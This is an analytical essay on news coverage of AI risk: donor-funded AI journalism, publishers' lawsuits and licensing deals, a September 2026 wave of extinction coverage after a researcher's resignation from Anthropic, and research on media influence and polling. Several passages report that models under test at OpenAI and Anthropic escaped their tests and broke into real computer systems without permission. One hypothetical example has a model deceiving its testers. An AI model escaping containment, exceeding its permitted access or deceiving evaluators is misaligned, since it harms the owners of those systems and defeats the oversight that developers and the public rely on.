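Critics of Tarbell also tend to combine two accusations that need different evidence: that donors who fear AI want more alarming coverage, and that investors in Anthropic want coverage that helps the company. A researcher could test the first by comparing how often fellows and their colleagues on the same beat describe catastrophic risks, and the second by checking whether fellows cover Anthropic less critically than OpenAI when the two companies do similar things. Evidence for one accusation might even count against the other, because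 more alarm about AI could easily hurt Anthropic's share price.

The firewall doesn't stop donors from increasing the amount of AI coverage. Suppose two AI reporters at a newspaper each file two stories a week, and a fellow arrives and does the same. The newspaper's AI coverage rises by half, although no donor has seen a draft or suggested a topic. If agenda setting works, donors who want AI higher on the public agenda can simply pay for more reporters, without interfering in their work.

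Whether that is a problem depends partly on how good the reporting is. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organization Apollo Research, wrote that Tarbell's fellows had read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most reporters who called. Hobbhahn recommended a $10,000 donation to the center, which Manifund lists. The praise is informed, but it isn't independent evidence, because Hobbhahn is a source for these reporters and advocates funding them.

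Tarbell's selection of reporters could also matter. Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, written in a personal capacity, criticized many outlets for dismissing talk of human-level AI as marketing. A commenter objected that support for journalism shouldn't depend on such views, and the author agreed that skeptical coverage was legitimate. The exchange shows how a test of "understanding of AI" could unintentionally become a test of opinion. One way to find out whether the program changes what reporters write would be to compare fellows' later work with that of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Comparing the two groups' earlier articles would show whether the program selects for a point of view.

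### Lawsuits, licensing deals and lost readers

News companies also have financial disputes with the industry they cover. For about three years, the *New York Times* has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. In Portside's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (2026), Jason Pramas writes that the Boston Institute for Nonprofit Journalism has joined 59 other publishers in a similar suit, and that together they control more than 500 outlets. Pramas, who argues that AI companies have harmed journalism, discloses that he runs the institute.

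Other publishers have chosen to license their articles to AI companies. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to a deal with OpenAI in 2024. A publisher with such a deal might prefer its customer to prosper, while one that is suing might welcome evidence that AI companies behave badly.

Publishers that have done neither still have money at stake. Pramas cites Reuters Institute figures showing that Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, though it is unclear how much of the drop AI caused. In a Pew Research Center study, people clicked through to another website in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. Almost every news organization that covers AI therefore has a reason to resent it.

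The usual reply is that reporters don't share in damages or license fees, and that newsrooms keep business staff out of editorial decisions. That is a fair answer to the claim that publishers order hostile articles, but reporters may still resent AI because they fear for their own jobs. Even so, resentment over copyright and lost readers would more naturally produce stories about theft and unemployment than about extinction, so it does little to explain the September coverage.

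Comparing newspapers by their deals can also mislead, because differences in coverage may predate the deals. In Vicsek and colleagues' figures, the *Wall Street Journal* covers AI more favorably than the *New York Times*, as the conflict-of-interest theory would predict, but the articles date from 2021 and 2022, before the lawsuit or the license existed. Any study of their influence would have to measure how each newspaper's coverage changed after the deals were made.

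### Paid campaigns

Companies and advocacy groups can also pay to influence politics directly, and reporters then cover the result. Tofel writes that OpenAI spent about as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan in the spring of 2026 as it had given newsrooms over several years through the Lenfest Institute, one of its intermediaries. Safety groups also have large sums. According to Freethink, the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021, and reporters should mention the donation when they cover the institute's lobbying.

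Defenders of such campaigns say that they are ordinary political speech, that both sides use them, and that journalists remain free to ignore or criticize them. This defense holds as long as the audience knows who is paying. Campaigning and journalism are harder to separate when a campaigner also funds journalism about campaigns. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records a grant of $150,000 for reporting on subjects that include "lobbying efforts shaping AI policy". The institute does such lobbying itself. A sensible way to check the arrangement is to see whether the reporters it helps pay for ever investigate lobbying by safety groups.

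### Should reporters disclose a source's beliefs?

Freethink's critique, whose author wrote the book *The Techlash*, also argues that two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationalism, are behind most of the extinction warnings and that reporters seldom mention them. Effective altruism holds that people should use evidence and careful reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Rationalism, which developed around the online forum LessWrong, aims to improve how people think and make decisions. The author asks journalists to explain who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it, and who pays for that person's work whenever they report fears of uncontrollable AI.

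There is a good argument for disclosing connections between experts, even if no one is acting in bad faith. Readers reasonably take ten experts' warnings more seriously than one expert's. But if all ten learned the argument on the same forum and work for organizations with the same donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion separately. Readers can't account for this unless they know about the connections.

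A source's background doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Effective altruists may have taken up AI risk because the arguments persuaded them, in which case their membership results from how they judged the evidence. The Freethink article says journalists needn't denounce these sources, only put them in context. It also says that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" at this point, but validity matters most to a reader deciding how worried to be.

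Consistency is another difficulty. The article quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the site's ideas had clearly influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, a disclosure rule would cover many of the executives who promise enormous benefits as well as the people who predict disaster. Freethink's author concentrates on the pessimists, on the grounds that optimists build things while pessimists try to stop them. But people who build AI for a living usually have more money at stake than people who warn about it.

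Beliefs are also harder to establish than financial ties. Neither movement has a definitive membership list, and a researcher may accept a grant from an effective altruist foundation without sharing its outlook. Labeling that person an effective altruist could mislead readers about as badly as leaving the movement out. Reporters can usually check employers, funders and shareholdings, so these belong in the article whenever they are relevant to the claim. The movement belongs there when the source identifies with it and its ideas help explain the prediction.

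How much the source matters depends on the claim. If a safety group reports that a model deceived its testers, another laboratory can repeat the test, and readers can learn more from the result than from the group's beliefs. If a member of the same group puts the chance of human extinction at 20%, nobody can test that estimate with an experiment. Readers then have to rely much more on the forecaster's judgment, so it is more useful to know what shaped it.

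## How did AI extinction become the lead story in September 2026?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his former employers were "gambling with our lives". Six days later, ABC and NBC led their evening newscasts with the dangers of AI. More senior people had given much the same warning since 2023 with far less effect, so the content of the warning alone can't explain the coverage.

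### The incidents of the summer

When Coxon resigned, reporters could connect the warning to recent events. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models they were testing had escaped the tests and entered real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's case was the July incident involving Hugging Face. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press article, that both companies had paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

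Unlike most stories about loss of control, the Hugging Face incident had already happened, and OpenAI had acknowledged it, so reporters didn't have to rely on forecasts. It also led to more news. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter after the incident, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

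More warnings came just before the resignation. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a blog post from the previous week in which the same chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that managing the risks "could go very wrong".

### September 8 and 9

The *Wall Street Journal* published news of the resignation as an exclusive just before 8 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, September 8, according to The Daily Wire. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears*, Ramkumar (2026) reported that Coxon's colleagues were using words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" about the race to build AI systems that can improve themselves. Coxon thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

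Coxon's posts on X were blunter. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Burns It All Down as He Quits* (Durante, 2026) quotes several. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) aligned with human intentions. In a later post, Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low and that the concern was future systems.

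Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger's reply made the story "vastly more explosive". Unlike a departing employee, who may have a grievance, Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Many people saw the post as either a public relations disaster or an attempt to market Anthropic's products through fear. Axios pointed out that leading figures in the field had been giving similar odds for years. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon. Marks wrote that senior employees were generally the most worried, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*.

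The same day, *The Joe Rogan Experience*, one of the most popular podcasts in the United States, released an episode with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting AI catastrophe.

By Wednesday the story had reached television and Congress. PBS News Hour's *September 9, 2026* (2026) opened with the resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Lichtenberg reported that within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

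### From the resignation to the newscasts

Three heads of AI companies, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, urged a slowdown in AI development, which may have kept the story from fading over the weekend. Lennard (2026) noted their calls in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an opinion piece published in The Intercept on September 14. AI stocks had fallen in the preceding days.

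ABC and NBC led with AI that evening. Graham complained about doomsday warnings from ABC's David Muir and from NBC's Tom Llamas and Savannah Guthrie. The executives' statements seem to have done more than the resignation to put AI at the top of the newscasts, because they were newer and came from more powerful people. President Trump may also have contributed. The Associated Press reported that on September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", but without knowing the hour of the remark, it is hard to tell whether the newscasts were partly reacting to it.

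Over the next two weeks, the story shifted toward governments. In a piece titled *Fox News*, the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), which is hostile to the network, summarized 20 hours of Fox programs from the week ending September 20 and concluded that Fox had defended the AI industry. Fox also interviewed Coxon, who said that Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China. On September 24, the Future of Life Institute responded to world leaders' calls at the United Nations to rein in the race to superintelligence. On September 28, it responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models.

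The White House held a summit on AI at the end of September. In *We Are DOOMED*, a NewsBusters post of September 30, Houck (2026) attacked ABC and CBS for criticizing the lack of new regulation.

### The resignations of February

Researchers had also quit OpenAI and Anthropic seven months earlier. In *AI safety shake-up*, published by Scripps News on February 16, Barrett (2026) reported that some of the people responsible for safety guardrails at the two companies had publicly left within the past week. One was Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team, who warned that "the world is in peril".

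Sharma's post got roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. Forlini (2026), a *Fortune* reporter, put Coxon's at more than 150 million on the afternoon of September 10, about 44 hours after the *Journal* published its exclusive. Coxon's post therefore got about 150 times as many views in nearly the same amount of time. The post in which Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, about 4% of Coxon's total.

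These figures count how often X displayed a post, and one person can account for several views. The AP was therefore wrong to report that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million "people" overnight, and Lichtenberg made a similar mistake by referring to 100 million accounts. The gap in views between the two resignations is still far too large for repeat viewing to explain.

Credentials don't explain the difference in attention either. Sharma had worked on safeguards, while Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. If newsrooms and readers had ranked the warnings by expertise in safety, Sharma's should have drawn more attention.

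Coxon's message, however, was easier to turn into a headline. Coxon named two companies, a technology and a deadline, whereas Sharma's phrase "The world is in peril" includes no cause or date. The *Journal* had an exclusive, which gave it a reason to display the story prominently, and several current employees confirmed within hours that they shared the fear. A reporter covering Sharma's warning would have had to find that confirmation.

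Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of them vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Ramkumar, who wrote the *Journal* article, told PBS News Hour that the warning broke through partly because Coxon "no longer has skin in the game". That is an overstatement, because Axios reported that Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, although an OpenAI investor would hardly profit from telling the public that the company was behaving irresponsibly.

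### A public ready to listen

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, emphasizes the audience more. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He argues that the Hugging Face incident and AI's striking results in mathematics had dried the ground by September, as people outside the industry began to think they should care about AI.

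Lichtenberg points to a different change, growing anger about data centers. Polls in February and March 2026 found majority opposition to them for the first time. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centers rapidly was good, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. On this view, Sharma's warning came just as opinion was turning, while Coxon's reached an audience that already distrusted the industry.

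People can be angry about electricity bills and oppose a data center without fearing extinction, and can even think that AI is overrated. Their anger could still have helped Coxon, since people who distrust a company are quicker to share an insider's accusation against it. The Hugging Face incident is more directly connected to the warning. Ramkumar's article, Marks's post and the AP report all cite the summer's incidents as evidence that AI systems can behave in ways their makers don't want.

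The July letter shows that a receptive public wasn't enough to make AI extinction the lead story. It came after opinion on data centers had turned and soon after the Hugging Face incident. More than 1,100 people signed it, including some far senior to Coxon, yet Lichtenberg treats the response in September as unprecedented. One likely reason for the difference is that the signatories asked for policy tools, a much less dramatic subject than the end of humanity. The letter also had no single person at its center for reporters to interview or critics to attack.

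### Coordination and chance

Some critics thought someone had planned the whole wave. Atlantico's *L’alerte Coxon décodée, manipulation médiatique et enjeux géopolitiques de l’IA* (2026), published in France on September 12, described the response to the resignation as orchestrated and political.

Lambert accepts a much weaker version of this claim, calling the episode "not a mass political campaign, but rather an opportunistic media coordination". Coxon had clearly arranged the *Journal* exclusive before posting. Lambert also suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, but the only evidence Lambert offers is that this is normal practice. Kokotajlo's appearance on Rogan's podcast made the day look like a campaign, though Lambert doesn't show that anyone coordinated the dates. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how widely the post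 would spread.

If such coordination is normal, it can't by itself explain why September was so different. Advocacy groups presumably wanted to publicize Sharma's resignation too. With planning, they can get a story into a major newspaper and get a post its first few thousand shares, but they couldn't have guaranteed 150 million views or made Cruz agree with Sanders.

The role of chance is harder to assess. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for what happens when a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more people repeat it. In a related process, the information cascade, people adopt a belief because many others have endorsed it, instead of relying on their own judgment. Small accidents can start either one. An early post might spread because a popular account happened to share it at a busy hour, while a nearly identical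 post goes unnoticed.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence about whether Coxon was right. It is also poor evidence about why the post spread, because nobody can rerun the evening without Hubinger's reply. X could partly test the reply's effect by releasing data on who shared the post in the first hours. If views were already climbing steeply before Hubinger replied, his reply mattered less than Axios thought.

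The most convincing explanation combines these factors. The summer's incidents help explain why a resignation drew more attention in September than in February, and the current employees' support helps explain why it drew more than the July letter. Neither factor makes a 150-fold difference in views predictable, and luck probably accounts for much of its size.

### Was it a media storm?

The September wave looks like a media storm, but the evidence is mostly about social media and a few newscasts, while Boydstun and colleagues' thresholds apply to front pages. Under those thresholds, coverage must rise by at least 150% in a week, take up at least a fifth of the front page and last at least a week.

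Duration is the easiest threshold to judge. AI led the newscasts on September 14, the seventh day of the story, counting from the resignation. PBS, the AP, *Fortune* and Axios had covered it by then, and the subject was still in the news at the end of the month. But the definition requires coverage to stay above the size threshold for the whole week, which a lead story on one evening doesn't establish.

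Whether coverage rose fast enough depends on how broadly a researcher defines the topic. AI was already in the news in early September because of school bans, data centers and OpenAI's warnings. If a newspaper had run six front-page stories on AI in the week before the resignation, it would have needed 15 the following week to meet the growth threshold of 150%. Extinction had received much less coverage, so the same percentage rise would have been easy, but a newspaper like the *New York Times* would have needed about 11 front-page stories on extinction alone to reach the size threshold.

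Television coverage has to be measured differently, by airtime. A half-hour newscast contains roughly 22 minutes of news, so a network would have had to average a little over four minutes on AI each night for a week to give it a fifth of the news. NewsBusters reports what led on September 14 but doesn't give airtime totals.

The order of events is clearer than the amount of coverage. The *Journal* article, Coxon's posts and Hubinger's reply came before most of the politicians' reactions, which fits an explanation based on news values better than Bennett's indexing theory. Indexing fits the later weeks better, when heads of government, the United Nations and the White House supplied much of the news. The networks led with the story on September 14, between these two phases and after senators and executives had spoken. That was later than the typical peak of a media storm, which Litterer, Jurgens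 and Card found comes within the first few days. The executives' call for a slowdown may have started a second surge of coverage before the first had ended.

### Did reporters simply repeat the industry's claims?

On September 24, the technology journalist Bode made one of the angriest cases against the coverage. Coxon and others had offered "zero evidence", Bode argued, and reporters had passed on their fears because doing so brought clicks without challenging anyone powerful. In Bode's view, talk of doom helps AI companies exaggerate what their software can do, prepares the public for laws that protect those companies, and lets executives avoid blame for their decisions.

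Bode is right that the September stories relied heavily on testimony. Hubinger's 10% estimate is an informed judgment, not an experimental result. Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere but agrees there is no proof that AI improving itself would lead to the dangers these researchers forecast. Lambert expects human bottlenecks and the weaknesses of current models to slow the process.

Durante's article for Mediaite also shows that some of the repetition was careless. It quoted Coxon as writing that AI "could" kill everyone, but its headline exaggerated this to "will". It said Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, when the three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also made Hubinger's statement more reassuring than it was, reporting that Hubinger had clarified that the possibility of human extinction was low, when Hubinger had said only that the risk from present models was low.

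But Bode also misdescribes the warning when he says the press told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. The posts that Durante quotes predict powerful future systems and don't mention awareness. The summer's incidents had shown that a system doesn't need to be conscious to break into computers. Bode also mocks Coxon's four months at Anthropic without mentioning the earlier work at OpenAI.

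The charge of laziness doesn't fit all of the coverage either, since the AP and Axios did more than copy out a post. The AP report included skeptics who see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Axios explained that a researcher who says "10%" may mean little more than deep uncertainty, while an ordinary reader takes it as something like the odds of a plane crash.

In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, published by the French media-criticism outlet Arrêt sur images, Prévost (2026) called the coverage a "faillite journalistique" (journalistic failure) and described the week as another great media panic about AI that delighted the industry. A frightening product can also look valuable, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. But AI stocks fell that week, and senators from both parties expressed alarm. If the companies had planned the panic to please investors,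 the plan went badly at first.

### Did extinction distract from present harms?

Lennard argued that, whether or not the executives were sincere, talking about extinction was "a highly convenient way" to avoid discussing harms that AI was already causing. An executive who warns of a distant catastrophe can appear responsible without answering for a polluted river or a worker's lost job. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and support for bans on AI in classrooms were growing across party lines.

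Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, similarly complained that the press was spending time on science fiction while generative AI was hurting people. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, added that most of the AI industry's predictions had been wrong and that working in it makes people less reliable commentators. Ball's point helps correct the assumption that insiders must know best. Lambert, too, describes a "religious energy" inside the companies that distorts judgment. But insiders see unreleased models and failed tests that outsiders don't, so a reporter has reason to consult both groups.

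The distraction argument has some theoretical support. If front pages and newscasts have limited space, as Hilgartner and Bosk argued, a network that spends four minutes on extinction can't spend them on water pollution. But the argument lacks evidence that extinction stories replaced stories about present harms. They could just as well have replaced stories about sport, or made editors more interested in AI generally. Counting stories about data centers, jobs and chatbots before and after September 8 would help settle the question.

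The distinction between present and future harm was also less clear in September than in 2023. AI models had already broken into real companies' systems, so coverage of loss of control could now include actual events. The break-ins weren't a distraction, though a critic can reasonably object that reporters extrapolated too far from them to extinction.

### A campaign for regulation?

Bonilla, writing from the right, charged that the media had "launched a campaign" for regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its largest companies. Concern about capture is reasonable, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits and lawyers that would ruin a startup. A slowdown could also benefit the leading companies if it made it harder for others to catch up. Bode, writing from the left, also expected protectionist AI laws, although he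 wants stronger regulation in the public interest.

The charge is much more plausible for some rules than for others. An expensive licensing system might protect Anthropic and OpenAI, but Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would hurt them most, because they are among the few companies trying to build it. Bonilla would also need to show that the networks intended to help the industry. ABC and NBC could have led with the same story simply because it was frightening, it involved famous people and their rivals were covering it.

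NewsBusters' view of CBS also changed with the subject. On September 15, Bonilla praised the network for letting viewers decide. By the end of the month, Houck was attacking CBS, along with ABC, for its report on the White House summit. NewsBusters seems to have objected to support for regulation as well as to alarm about AI.

### Was the alarm overdue?

Others thought the coverage was overdue. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation*, argued that recent reports of AI's destructive power justified both fear and aggressive regulation. The case for this view is that leading researchers had been warning of extinction for years, and AI systems had now escaped from tests at two companies. If the chance of catastrophe is even roughly 10%, a week at the top of the newscasts is very little coverage.

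The argument's weak point is whether the warning is true, which past neglect doesn't establish. The sudden attention came from a viral post more than from new evidence about extinction. The break-ins were new evidence that companies could fail to contain their models, which is relevant to the risk but doesn't establish its size.

Forlini, who covers AI full time, had a more practical complaint: the post left people anxious without telling them what to do. That is a fair criticism of the posts that went viral, but Coxon had told the *Journal* that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, which readers who saw only the posts could easily have missed.

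*On the Media*, a public radio program about journalism, treated the dispute itself as the story. In WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, broadcast on September 18, host Brooke Gladstone interviewed Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* about how two competing narratives, one exaggerating AI's power and the other minimizing it, could both lead people to misunderstand the technology and what to do about it. The interview took up about 20 minutes of a 50-minute program. The rest covered companies using Reddit to manipulate AI search results and research on how persuasive chatbots are, so extinction didn't displace more immediate problems, at least on this program.

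## Does news coverage change public opinion and policy on AI?

McCombs and Shaw's correlations in Chapel Hill couldn't show whether the news had caused voters' priorities. Researchers can test this by randomizing when stories appear, but they need journalists to agree.

### An experiment with real news outlets

The best evidence comes from *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017). The researchers spent nearly five years recruiting and coordinating 48 mostly small American outlets. Of these, 33 took part in the main experiment and the rest helped with trial runs.

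For each test, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate. Two to five outlets volunteered to cover it, and their journalists agreed on a narrower subject and wrote the articles as they normally would. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose one for the articles to run in, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets published as usual. Because the articles had to work in either week, they couldn't be about breaking news.

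King and colleagues ran 35 of these tests between October 2014 and March 2016. On the first day after publication, the number of Twitter posts about the policy area was 19.4% higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect shrank over the following days and was close to zero by the sixth. In total, about three extra articles led to 13,166 extra posts.

The paper's headline figure, a 62.7% increase, compares the extra posts from the whole week with the posts from one average day. Measured against the whole week's posts, the increase was 10.4%.

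An additional 3,287 authors posted on the first day, so the increase didn't come only from a few enthusiasts posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles, but this doesn't mean the articles persuaded anyone, since people who already agreed with them may have spoken up.

This is strong evidence that news can cause public discussion, because readers' interests had no influence on which week the articles ran. It is weaker evidence about the wave of AI coverage in September 2026, because the researchers chose quiet weeks and small outlets, and AI wasn't one of their policy areas. They also looked informally at a surprise *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, after which discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day. Larger outlets may well have larger effects, but the researchers didn't randomize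 that story, and they looked for cases in which little else was happening.

Twitter posts also don't measure what people think the country's priorities should be. The television experiments that Iyengar and co-authors published in 1982 come closer. After watching several days of newscasts that the researchers had secretly edited to add stories about one national problem, volunteers rated that problem as more important.

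In the more recent *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with a major outlet, on subjects including crime, the economy and the environment. They found only limited influence on what people knew and thought. This and King's earlier result can both be true, since an article can prompt someone to talk about immigration without changing their mind about it.

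### Do extinction stories distract readers from present harms?

Several critics of the September coverage said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. An editorial in *Nature* had already made this argument in 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked why people shouldn't care about both.

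The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether readers care about both the catastrophic dangers of AI and its present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. Each participant saw randomly assigned news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic danger, some were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some were about benefits. Participants then said how much various AI risks concerned them.

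The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, concludes that this is evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which fear of one risk makes a person worry less about another.

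But participants saw a few headlines once and answered questions soon afterward, so the experiments can't show whether the added concern lasts, or whether months of such stories would make people more worried or bore them. The experiments also measured concern, and a person can be very worried about both extinction and deepfakes, but editors have limited space and senators have limited time, so they have to choose which to focus on.

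The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for institutions than for readers. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, but it treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Critics still have to show causation. Some say that extinction talk drew investment and hype to AI, and so drew attention away from its harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.

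### Worry and priority

Before September 2026, few Americans named AI when pollsters asked for a single issue. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts, 1% chose AI as the most important issue for Congress. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. The economy got 29% and healthcare 5%, while AI didn't reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list.

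EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of October 8–12, after the wave, in which 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1% from May, because the May question allowed one answer and the October question allowed several. In October, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% healthcare and 64% the war with Iran. To measure the effect of the September coverage, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after it.

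In Gallup's midterm survey of October 1–19, which asked registered voters to rate 11 issues, 30% called data center construction extremely important to their vote. 50% said the same of the economy, 50% of healthcare, and 47% of the situation in Iran. Data center construction fell outside the group of leading concerns, which included immigration and crime as well as these three (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*).

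Comparing these polls with each other is risky because their wording differs. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, overlapping with Gallup's, in which 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote. Gallup's figure of 50% is for "extremely important". The choice of adverb seems to account for much of the 34-point gap. Comparing AI with the economy within each poll is safer. In the AP-NORC poll, people named AI about 41% as often as the economy. In Gallup's, they rated data centers extremely important about 60% as often as the economy. Voters may care more about data centers than about AI in general, but two differently worded polls can't establish that.

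Polls clearly show that the public is worried about AI. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, two weeks after the networks led with AI, and 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders of the Associated Press reported, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. A Quinnipiac poll from the same week, which EconoTimes also describes, found that 91% considered guardrails for AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

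Some of this worry predates the September coverage. Gallup's finding that more workers feared losing their jobs to technology appeared on September 15. The next day, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the past year. Both polls measured change since 2025, and most of that period came before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8.

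Widespread worry about AI has little effect on voters' priorities, perhaps partly because the parties don't offer a clear choice. Voters who see no difference between two candidates on AI can't choose between them on that issue, however much AI frightens them. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a *New York Times*/Siena poll, but few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better on the issue (Ortutay and Sanders).

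AI also did badly when Pew asked in July what people wanted to hear about, rather than what would decide their vote, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation. But Pew asked before September, so the result doesn't rule out that some voters later wanted to hear about AI and found nobody to vote for.

### Issues people can't observe for themselves

In *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* (1978), the communication researcher Harold Zucker argued that the news has more influence on public concern when people have little direct experience of an issue. He compared several years of American television news with Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Heavy coverage tended to come before a rise in public concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not about unemployment, the cost of living or crime, which people are more likely to experience directly.

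By this reasoning, coverage should have a large effect on opinion about extinction risk. Nobody has experienced extinction, and very few people have watched an AI system break out of a test. Everyone else learns about the risk from journalists, films, social media and conversation. In the headline experiments, a few lines of text were enough to increase concern about catastrophe, which fits this reasoning.

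Zucker's account allows an issue that people can't observe directly to rank high. Most Americans know the war with Iran only through the news, yet it came third in Gallup's list. The Daily Signal's *What’s connecting with voters right now?* describes a 2026 poll in which 14% of voters named Iran as the most important political issue and another 15% named foreign policy. However, the war had been in the news since about March, and Americans were paying more for gas. The risk of extinction from AI had only a few weeks of intense coverage and no effect on household budgets. If AI stayed in the headlines for as long as the war has and still ranked low, that would be much stronger evidence that the public had heard the warnings and put other problems first.

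Data centers are harder to classify. People can see one being built and hear its cooling fans, and everyone can see an electricity bill. But a bill doesn't show how much of an increase came from data centers and how much from fuel prices or grid repairs. Most people depend on reporters, campaigners or neighbors to connect their bills to data centers.

Polling supports the idea that direct experience isn't the main source of opposition. *Poll*, from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that 44% of voters expected new AI data centers to affect the country negatively, while 19% expected a positive effect. Awareness had climbed sharply since May. Opposition had grown most among suburban women, Midwesterners and people aged 30 to 54, not among the voters closest to construction.

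This is what Zucker's theory would predict if people were learning from the news about data centers they had never seen. But voters who live near a site may have turned against it earlier, which would leave less room for their opposition to grow. Voters who live farther away may also have learned about data centers mostly from Facebook groups or campaign advertising rather than from journalists.

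### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that they sided against the industry almost every time. According to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026), the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water and air pollution.

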